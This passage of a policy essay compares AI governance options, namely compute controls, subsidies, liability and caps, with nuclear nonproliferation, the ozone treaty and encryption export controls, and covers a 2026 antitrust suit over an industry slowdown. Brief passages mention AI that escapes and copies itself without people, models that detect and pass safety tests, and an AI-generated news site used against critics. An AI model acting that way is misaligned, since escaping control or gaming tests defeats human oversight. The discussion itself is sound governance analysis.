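The programme has been slow partly because less enriched fuel did not always work as well. Engineers had to get similar performance from it in the same space, and some reactors could not do their scientific work with the fuels available. In Russia, however, the main obstacle was a lack of interest. The National Academies found, according to NS Energy, that Russia could convert most of its remaining reactors fairly easily, but gave this low priority and had almost stopped working with the United States on it.

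Countries with nuclear power stations may want their own enrichment plants in case foreign suppliers cut them off, but the same plants could make material for weapons. To give these countries an alternative, the IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which received its first uranium in 2019. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor, and an IAEA member state can buy some if it cannot get fuel elsewhere for political reasons.

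The bank cost about $150 million. The investor Warren Buffett provided $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, and governments gave most of the rest. No country used the bank in its first five years, though an emergency reserve can succeed without being used. The bank offers little to a government that wants an enrichment plant so that it can build a bomb later.

### The Khan network

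Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took centrifuge designs and details of suppliers back to Pakistan in 1975, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya planned to install 10,000 centrifuges and reportedly spent about $100 million. It also received a weapon design.

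American and British intelligence uncovered the sales to Libya with the help of informants in the network. In October 2003 they arranged for a German ship carrying centrifuge parts made in Malaysia to be diverted. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, almost 30 years after taking the designs.

Libya had the designs and many of the parts for an enrichment plant but never managed to build a working one, because it lacked practical experience, which is harder to buy. The historian Alisa Carrigan has proposed limiting the spread of such hands-on knowledge. *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"* (2008) objects that no permanent line separates this knowledge from what people can read in books, so controlling one would mean controlling the other. The resulting "Knowledge Nonproliferation Treaty" would divide humanity into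 those allowed to know and those not allowed. Restrictions on AI research would face the same objection.

### Uranium and model weights

The nuclear case supports controlling specialised equipment and materials. According to *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022), the NPT's controls cover nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making, processing or using it, so they don't affect most of industry. AI controls could similarly cover AI chips and the machines that make them, as in the draft AI treaty described earlier.

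The nuclear comparison is much weaker after somebody has trained a dangerous model. Every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, but a copy of a model costs almost nothing. Pakistan needed years of work and a large plant before it could use Khan's designs, whereas a thief could use stolen weights as soon as they had enough chips to run them.

Nuclear inspectors also deal with fewer capable actors than AI inspectors would, and nearly all of them are governments. They can weigh uranium and take swabs inside a plant to detect tiny traces of enriched material. No test as simple as these would show what a data centre's chips are computing.

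Low-enriched uranium is a better substitute than a safe open-weight model because its safety doesn't depend on the user's cooperation. Someone who steals it cannot use it in a bomb without enriching it further, which is much harder than removing a model's safeguards. But enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a country with its own centrifuges could do the rest fairly quickly.

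### The Montreal Protocol

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The main cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which had replaced ammonia in refrigerators and which manufacturers also used in aerosols and insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, originally required richer countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As companies developed substitutes, governments made the rules stricter, requiring richer countries to stop almost all production and use by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

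Chemical companies had studied possible substitutes in the 1970s but had little reason to develop them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. The Montreal Protocol gave them a guaranteed market for substitutes. The small number of large producers also helped. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Members restricted trade with countries outside the protocol, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. In 1990 the United States introduced a tax starting at $1.37 per pound of the main CFCs, which encouraged businesses to switch before the ban.

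Richer countries also created a fund to pay poorer ones for the extra cost of switching. In 1999, the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories over ten years. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Montreal Protocol, says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have now been phased out.

The fund still depends on regular negotiations. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the next three years, of which only $360 million was new money. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that an expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23–1.69 billion. The agreed amount is 41–57% of that estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate.

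Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to reduce HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Governments could correct the mistake more easily because they already had a treaty, a fund and scientific panels.

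### Illegal CFC-11

In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. The gas lasts for decades in the atmosphere, and its concentration should have fallen steadily after production ended. Instead, the fall slowed from 0.8% a year between 2002 and 2012 to 0.5% between 2014 and 2018 (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*). The 2018 study estimated that emissions in 2014–2016 averaged 67,000 tonnes a year, about 13,000 tonnes more than in 2002–2012.

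Old refrigerators and foam still release CFC-11, so the researchers had to show that the extra gas came from new production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected it in air blowing from China, and weather models helped trace it to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports estimates for eastern China of 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 and 13,400 in 2014–2017. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had meanwhile found widespread illegal use by Chinese foam makers of CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives, according to the group's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

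China stepped up its inspections after the discovery. By 2019 annual global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes, and eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the decline. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that China has also phased out CFC-12, a related chemical that factories often make alongside CFC-11.

Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the illegal production released 120,000 to 440,000 extra tonnes by 2019. This would delay the ozone layer's recovery by five to 16 months globally and by up to three years over Antarctica. More of the gas remains in foam and will continue to leak out.

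A legal exemption may do more damage. The protocol allows companies to use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% escapes. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) project that 3.6% will escape over the rest of the century if nothing changes. This could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by six to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

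Scientists could not fully locate the rest of the extra CFC-11, partly because few regions have suitable monitoring stations. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 governments discussed building more stations and taking new measures against illegal trade, but reached no decision on either.

### What made CFCs easier to replace

Of the three cases, the Montreal Protocol best supports combining controls with incentives. A similar agreement on AI could require developers to give up dangerous systems, while helping poorer countries get safe ones and restricting trade with countries that refuse to join. The small number of companies that supply advanced chips would make these restrictions easier to enforce, as the small number of large CFC producers did under the Protocol.

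Refrigerator buyers only wanted to keep food cold, so hardly anyone had a reason to insist on CFCs once a substitute cooled well enough at a reasonable price. By contrast, some people want dangerous AI because it is dangerous, and no safe substitute can satisfy them.

Cheating on the CFC ban was also easier to detect than secret AI training would be, and did less damage. Every tonne of CFC-11 has to be manufactured, and the gas eventually mixes into air that scientists can sample from another country without permission. Even so, about five years passed between the start of the unexpected rise in emissions and the public report. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay because the damage built up slowly. Secret AI training releases no comparable substance, and someone could copy the resulting model many times before anyone noticed.

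### Encryption that left the country as a book

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software because it could prevent intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications. Companies could generally export mass-market products only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try.

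In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email with much stronger keys. Copies soon appeared on foreign computers. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. It could easily detect the leak, since anyone could find PGP online, but it couldn't get the copies back.

US export rules treated printed books differently from software, so Zimmermann's supporters published PGP's source code on paper. For a later version, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program legally. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish encryption code, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment.

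Meanwhile, cheaper computing made the exportable keys useless.

| Date | Key length | Equipment | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One specialised machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |

American software companies lost sales because of the controls and had to spend money making separate versions for export. Foreign competitors had no such limits. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government removed most of the restrictions in January 2000.

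The export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary commercial products, since companies such as Netscape obeyed them. They also left a lasting weakness that researchers found in 2015. Attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using old export-grade keys, then break those keys with about $100 of rented computing.

In 1993 the government had also proposed a substitute, the Clipper chip, which provided strong encryption but let officials obtain the keys with legal authorisation. Few people wanted to buy a product designed to let the government listen, especially when others offered encryption without that feature, and the project soon failed.

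### How secure websites became normal

Strong encryption was legal after 2000, but most websites still didn't use it. To set up a secure connection, which browsers mark with "https", a site needs a certificate showing that it controls its web address. Certificates often cost tens or hundreds of dollars a year, and owners had to install and renew them by hand, which could matter more than the price for a small site.

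In December 2015 a nonprofit project called Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public, with software that could install and renew them automatically. Its early backers included Mozilla, Cisco, Akamai and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Firefox users loaded about 40% of web pages over secure connections at the time, and 81% by February 2020. Let's Encrypt then served 192 million websites with 13 staff and a yearly budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site.

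Pressure from Google, as well as free certificates, led websites to adopt encryption. Google began to favour secure sites slightly in its search results in 2014, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser labelled all other sites "Not secure". Free certificates gave site owners an easy way to avoid these small penalties. No government had to ban insecure websites, and a few browser companies could influence almost every site.

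This is encouraging for AI developers who want to make safety the default. A safeguard that is free, installs automatically and comes with the most popular products may spread much faster than one that users have to seek out. The few companies that provide most cloud computing or app stores could put similar pressure on the makers of AI products.

Encryption is an unusually favourable case, however, because defence takes far less computation than attack, and no known AI safeguard gives defenders a comparable advantage. At the speed of the 1998 machine, finding a 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10^19 years, but using such a key adds almost no computation to loading a web page.

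The failed export controls on encryption are a closer match for AI once developers publish model weights, which are as hard to recall as PGP was. A private user's computer also shows little outward sign of what it is running. Training is different for now, because a frontier model needs a large cluster that governments can look for, whereas one programmer could write PGP at home. Falling training costs would gradually remove this difference.

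The remaining unencrypted websites also matter less than the remaining unsafe AI systems might. A site without encryption mainly puts its own visitors at risk, so the rise in encryption from 40% to 81% was a great improvement even though many pages remained unprotected. Wide adoption did not protect visitors from dishonest sites, because encryption secures a password only while it travels to the site. By the end of 2019, about three-quarters of phishing sites, which trick visitors into revealing passwords, also used secure connections, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body.

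## Keeping either approach in force for decades

Governments have kept the nuclear and ozone treaties going for decades by paying for inspections, negotiating new funds and revising the rules. A long-term AI policy would need similar upkeep, whether it relied on control or on incentives.

| | Control over compute | Incentives for safe systems |
|---|---|---|
| What officials must measure | Where chips are and what they compute | Whether a system is safe |
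| Who must keep cooperating | Rival states, chipmakers and data-centre owners | Legislatures, courts, auditors and customers |
| Main costs | Inspections, and the benefits of AI that nobody builds | Subsidies and research, or higher prices for users |
| Deterrents to cheating | Sanctions, sabotage or force | Fines, damages and lost sales |
| Effect of cheaper training | Limits must fall, and searches must reach smaller clusters | Safe systems must keep up with the frontier, and more actors must prefer them |

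Control has more parts that must all work at once. Suppose it depends on five things: inspectors, agreement between rival states, credible punishment, a concentrated chip industry, and limits that fall as training gets cheaper. If each has an independent 2% chance of failing in any year, and any one failure ends the system, its chance of lasting 20 years is 0.98^100, or about 13%. In practice, governments could repair some failures, and others would happen together, as when a war ends both inspections and diplomacy.

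Incentives usually weaken more gradually. If a government halves a subsidy, some buyers go back to unsafe systems and others keep using safe ones. A partial failure is still serious if even one actor still using an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe.

The concentrated chip industry may be the most durable of the things control needs. Barnett points out that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, and thinks that tracking new production would be considerably easier than finding chips already sold. But Sastry and colleagues warn that cutting a country off from chips gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. Governments may therefore lose their control over chips sooner if they use it more often.

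Subsidies need money every year. If safe systems cost 5% more and the world spent $1 trillion a year on AI, a subsidy covering the difference would cost $50 billion a year, and the bill would grow with the industry. A tax on AI would raise money instead. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that it could provide steady revenue for oversight, which would help pay for inspectors and auditors. But a government that came to rely on the money might be less willing to slow the industry down.

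### Why rivals might keep an agreement

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that rival states may have more reason to keep an agreement than people often assume. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligent AI first, and a 60% risk if its rival does. If the rival is rushing, the country does better by rushing too. But if the risk falls to 10% when both go slowly, a country that then starts to rush raises its own risk from 10% to 50%.

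Whether a government would still be tempted to rush depends on how much more it values winning than sharing the future with its rival. Suppose it values winning at 100, a shared future at V, and extinction at 0. If it puts the risk of extinction at 50% when it rushes alone and 10% when it waits, rushing is worth 50 and waiting is worth 0.9 × V, so it will wait if V is more than about 56. If it puts the risks at 5% and 1%, it will wait only if V is more than about 96.

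An agreement could therefore need little enforcement while both governments fear the technology, then collapse when either country gets a leader who doesn't. Each government also has to believe that the other is waiting, so they would still need inspectors. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

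Punishment has to remain credible too. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers will also be worried enough to act against others. Carlsmith suggests that members could build approved data centres where other members could easily attack them, so that a country leaving the agreement would risk losing its data centres. This would make cheating less attractive, but governments may not want to leave valuable sites exposed for decades.

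### Losses that governments could not reverse

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraining AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Ways to lose the option |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI or inference scaling; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can run and copy itself without people |
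| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence |

Although most of the political failures are reversible, a few years without control could do permanent damage because most of the losses involving knowledge or software cannot be undone. A new government could readmit inspectors that its predecessor had expelled, but it could not make researchers forget a better training method or recover every copy of a model.

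An AI escape would be the hardest of the almost irreversible losses to deal with. Barnett cites a report from the research organisation RAND on extreme responses, such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

Dependence on AI would build up more slowly. Barnett expects the immediate drawbacks of restraint to become more obvious to businesses, armed forces and individuals as they come to rely on AI. Investors are already building data centres on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving. People may also become attached to AI companions or credit AI with medical breakthroughs. Job losses and misuse could instead increase support for restraint. A government could reduce opposition to restraint by letting people keep using existing models, but only if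 those models were not already dangerous.

Barnett also expects AI companies to gain political power and lobby against restraint. Their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain personally from building it. The companies could use their own systems to influence public opinion, and Barnett cites a documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that aimed to discredit critics. But in September 2026 the leaders of several large developers publicly supported a slowdown, and subscribers sued their companies over it.

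Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. Governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, so Barnett recommends acting early. Taken alone, this argument could justify almost any restriction at almost any time. It is more persuasive for measures that impose little burden and keep options open, such as renting compute to small customers instead of selling them chips, or exchanging information with rivals about where large data centres are. Announcing a future ban could be counterproductive, because states might stockpile chips before it began.

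### Surveillance, concentrated power and delayed benefits

Keeping compute controls in force for decades would give whoever runs them lasting power over an important technology. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies might try to use a compute regulator against their competitors, and that governments might use it to suppress dissent. Hackers could also steal the information that regulators collected through monitoring, or take over a mechanism for switching chips off remotely.

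Carlsmith worries most about power becoming concentrated at the international level. Within one country, a regulator can approve new AI systems without building any, as aviation regulators do with aircraft. Between rival states, an approval body would need access to each side's most valuable technical secrets, and each side would suspect the other's staff of passing them home. Merging all development into one project or letting one country impose the rules on everyone else would avoid this problem, but either would give a few people control over the most powerful AI.

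Carlsmith also thinks that advocates of restraint sometimes neglect the danger of helping authoritarian states catch up. An agreement might officially freeze development everywhere while the country that is behind learns from the leader's safety reports. But uncontrolled development could also concentrate power, in a company or government that got far ahead. The danger is therefore a reason to prefer controls that leave development to several parties, rather than a decisive argument against restraint.

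The other main objection is that people would have to wait for the benefits. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith supposes that safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and also remove the risk of a non-AI catastrophe ending civilisation, which he puts at 0.1% a year. The minimum reduction in AI risk that would justify another year of delay is then between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The lower figure applies if the long-term future matters much more than the lives of people today.

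He thinks safety researchers could easily achieve this for several years, but perhaps not for decades. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now and generally finds delays of more than a few years not worthwhile. Both calculations assume enormous benefits from superintelligence. Someone who expects smaller benefits has less reason to object to a long delay.

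### Safeguards on control

Sastry and colleagues recommend five safeguards, the first of which is to exclude small-scale computing and ordinary chips from regulation. In 2022, the AI chips in data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a regulator could ignore almost every computer.

The second is to protect privacy, for instance by checking identity only for customers who rent very large amounts of compute. New technology might eventually let a chip report only whether its owner had followed the rules. The third is to restrict compute in advance only where the harm could be too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. For lesser harms, governments can usually rely on fines and lawsuits.

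The fourth safeguard is a review at least once a year, since a limit can become too loose or too strict. The last is to write legal protections into the system from the start. These could include limits on what information regulators may demand, appeals to the courts, independent inspectors within the agency, protection for whistleblowers, and public reports. Carlsmith adds sunset clauses, which would end the powers on a set date unless lawmakers renewed them.

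The first safeguard, leaving small clusters alone, may eventually conflict with the purpose of control. Once dangerous training becomes cheap enough to run on small clusters, a regulator can't prevent it without searching them, which would make it the kind of regulator the safeguard is meant to prevent. Sastry and colleagues accept that "ungovernable" compute will become more capable, and recommend using the larger, governable clusters to develop defences in the meantime. Sunset clauses create a similar difficulty, because each renewal gives opponents a chance to end controls that are still needed.

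### How incentives wear out

A company that has to pass a safety test has a reason to help write an easy one. Over decades it will have many chances to do so, through consultations, lobbying and jobs for former officials. Auditors who depend on developers for their fees may also become lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

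Even honest auditors would have to keep changing their tests. A test that works on current models may fail on later ones that can detect testing. An inspector counting chips has an easier job, although what a given number of chips can do also changes.

Subsidies can end suddenly. The US tax credit for wind power lapsed in 1999, 2001 and 2003, and new installations fell by more than 70% in the year after each lapse. If customers could afford safe AI only because of a subsidy, they might give it up just as quickly when the subsidy ended. Penalties depend less on yearly budgets, but a later government can reduce them or stop enforcing them.

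Incentives also have limited reach. A foreign developer with no customers or assets in a country has little reason to care about that country's taxes and courts, and a military programme may have no customers.

Incentives have one long-run advantage over control because knowledge is hard to take back. A compute cap becomes less effective once somebody discovers how to train models with less compute, whereas developers can keep using a cheaper way to make models safe after the research grant ends. Money spent on lowering the safety tax can therefore have a more lasting effect than money spent on compensating developers for paying it, but only as long as the method works on newer models.

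### When limits work better than prices

Governments face a similar choice with pollution, which they can either cap or tax. Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), showed that the two can produce identical results if the government knows all the costs and benefits. If it doesn't know the costs, a tax leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a cap leaves the cost of compliance uncertain. He derived a formula for the expected advantage of a price over a limit:

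D = s^2 × (B'' + C'') / (2 × C''^2)

The formula concerns the amount of something good, such as clean air or, in this case, safety. Its symbols have the following meanings.

- D is the expected advantage of using a price. A negative value means that a limit is better.
- s^2 is the variance of the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit of safety. It measures how unsure the government is about that cost.
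- B'' is the slope of the marginal benefit. It is negative because each extra unit of safety usually adds less than the one before.
- C'' is the slope of the marginal cost. It is positive because each extra unit usually costs more.

Suppose s^2 and C'' are both 1. If B'' is −3, D is −1 and the government should set a limit. If B'' is −0.5, D is +0.25 and it should set a price. The sign of D depends only on which slope is steeper, while greater uncertainty about costs increases the loss from choosing the wrong policy.

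Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. A government would do better to order that number than to offer a set price for each flight, because too few aircraft might turn up at that price. Preventing an AI catastrophe may be similar, if slightly too little safety could mean losing everything. Ordinary AI errors are better suited to prices, because preventing the thousandth mistaken refund is worth about as much as preventing the nine hundredth.

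Climate policy shows that the choice between a tax and a cap depends on how harm grows with each additional unit. In *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, Weitzman (2018) explains that carbon dioxide does its damage through the total accumulated in the atmosphere. Emissions over five or ten years add only a small fraction to that total, so the benefit of avoiding each tonne hardly changes, and economists generally find that a tax works better than a cap. By contrast, a single AI training run could do far more damage than the one before it.

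### Where the rule strains

Weitzman's formula assumes that uncertainty about marginal costs is small and that the cost and benefit curves are smooth near the best policy. Neither assumption suits a catastrophe that might begin at an unknown level of capability. If the government knows roughly where the danger begins, benefits change sharply there and a limit is better. If the danger could begin anywhere within a wide range, the expected benefit changes more gradually, which weakens the case for a limit. Even then, a price leaves the risk that developers will discover the dangerous level only by crossing it.

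The formula also assumes that costs and benefits vary independently. With AI they probably don't, since systems that are harder to make safe may also be more dangerous. In the example where D is +0.25, Weitzman's correction for a covariance of 0.5 between marginal costs and marginal benefits changes D to −0.25, so the government should switch from a price to a limit. Developers facing a fixed price would cut back on safety when it became expensive, which is when they would need more of it.

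The number of developers also matters, because a price lets those that can provide safety cheaply do more of it. In the example where B'' is −3, if ten similar developers had entirely independent costs, the formula for several producers would change D from −1 to +0.35, and a price would be better. But AI developers use similar chips and methods, so an unexpected problem for one is often a problem for all. With a correlation of 0.9 between their costs, D would be −0.87, and a limit would again be better.

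Weitzman also assumes that producers obey whichever policy the government chooses. But developers could evade a compute cap by hiding clusters, and even a cap that everyone obeyed would allow more dangerous models as methods improved. Governments can use the formula to help identify which harms need a firm limit, but not to predict whether that limit will remain effective.

In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) found that the rule could still guide each government's choice when several governments interact strategically, if their uncertainties are independent. That condition also looks doubtful for AI, because a discovery in one country can quickly change costs everywhere.

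A government can combine the two policies. Weitzman notes that a well-chosen price with upper and lower limits on quantity can do at least as well as either policy alone, because the government could always set the price or the limits so that they had no effect. However, enforcing the extra rules would take more officials.

### Caps with liability

Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a combination of this kind in *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*. Governments would cap the total compute behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and a system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second, about the rated 8-bit speed of 50,000 H100s. The first cap is a thousand times the draft treaty's limit, so it would allow much more powerful systems.

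Below the caps, developers would face strict liability for systems that are highly capable, autonomous and general. Courts could make any one of the responsible parties pay for all the damage. A developer would face only ordinary, fault-based liability if it showed that its system lacked one of the three properties or was safe and controllable. The same would apply to small systems, defined by a compute threshold at least ten times below the caps. These exceptions would reward developers for building less dangerous systems, such as capable ones that cannot act by themselves.

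Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describe how the caps would work. The compute used to train a larger model would count toward the total for any model distilled from it, so a developer could not avoid the cap by training a small copy. Large clusters would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep running. An international agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, and countries outside the agreement would have trouble buying advanced chips.

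Caps and liability could each cover some of the other's failures. The caps would apply to a developer too poor to pay for a disaster, and liability would still give a rich developer a reason to be careful if a dangerous model became possible below the caps. But neither would restrain a poor developer training a dangerous model below the caps. Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain. He also says that liability is ultimately not the right way to prevent large-scale harm, and wants licensing and safety regulation to take over from it.

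### Compute as a reward

Governments could also use access to compute to reward safe practice. Sastry and colleagues suggest subsidising compute for projects that reduce risk, such as cyberdefence, and making the resulting tools widely available. Renting compute works better than selling it, since a provider can stop renting to a developer that breaks its promises. The government would still have to check how developers used the subsidised compute, since they could otherwise use it to race faster.

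A larger version would be a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market prices, then resell or rent them out at a pace that safety research could match. Sastry and colleagues imagine a review every six months, after which the reserve might release only half of the chips customers had ordered. The reserve could refuse buyers it had not vetted, and chipmakers would still have a reason to expand because governments would buy what they made. But the reserve would need a lot of money at the start, its stored chips would lose value, and its officials would have great power over the industry.

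*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a proposal by Larsen and colleagues called Plan A, which uses a market instead. Countries would cap total production of compute and robots, and companies would bid for permits that they could resell. The government would share the proceeds among its citizens.

Regular payments might lead voters to defend the cap, which could help it survive a change of government, but voters might also ask for more permits if that would raise more money. An auction alone would not favour careful developers, and the highest bidder might be the one in the greatest hurry. If developers had to pass a safety audit before they could bid, the permits would become a reward for passing, but the auditors would then decide who could take part in the industry.

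### Restraint for a few years

Temporary controls on compute could also make later incentives cheaper. Suppose a safe system costs 50% more than an unsafe one, and safety researchers cut the extra cost by a third each year while the controls are in force. After four years, the safe system would cost only about 10% more. Governments that could not have afforded to subsidize the difference at first might then be able to, and they could relax the controls before cheaper training made them useless.

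Carlsmith supports restraint mainly as a way to gain time for this sort of research. He thinks a large coalition could probably prevent anyone, for at least a few years, from building AI capable of ending the world, but doubts it could do so for decades. If methods kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a secret project with 10% of the leaders' compute would take a little over two years to reach the leaders' frozen level, and one with 1% would take about four and a half. Restrictions on research could lengthen these times, while AI that automated the research could shorten them.

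He would have developers meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, rather than treat the delay as a single pause that ends when somebody declares the problem solved. Regulators would weigh the risk of continuing against the risk that a secret project was catching up. Such a system would have to let safety researchers use fairly capable AI, because human researchers are few and slow. Officials would therefore have to allow some work that could also make AI more powerful.

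The research might also go more slowly than hoped. If the safety tax were still 40% after four years, governments would have to extend controls that were becoming less effective or let competition resume while the tax was still that high. They could reduce this danger by deciding in advance what evidence would justify relaxing the controls, though Carlsmith warns against demanding near certainty while other risks continue.

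### The antitrust suit

Companies might try to organise a temporary slowdown themselves, but competition law could stop them. On 18 September 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers across the country.

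Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of the other three companies replied that they agreed. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

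Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies heavily on these public statements. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement and didn't just express similar opinions. That could be difficult, but the suit may still make executives more cautious about discussing a common pace.

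The plaintiffs object to competitors privately agreeing to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But a company that slows down alone can lose ground to its rivals, which is why the racing models in earlier sections supported a common rule.

Amodei had asked the government to help with the discussions or at least issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Officials have been unsympathetic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and protection from antitrust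 law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

This suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the largest companies from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debate whether antitrust law already lets competitors cooperate on safety or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance.

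Companies can probably do some safety work together without an antitrust exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room than the dispute suggests. Sharing a method for testing models is much easier to defend than agreeing when to release them. A law that set the pace for every developer would make a private agreement unnecessary, but President Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation.
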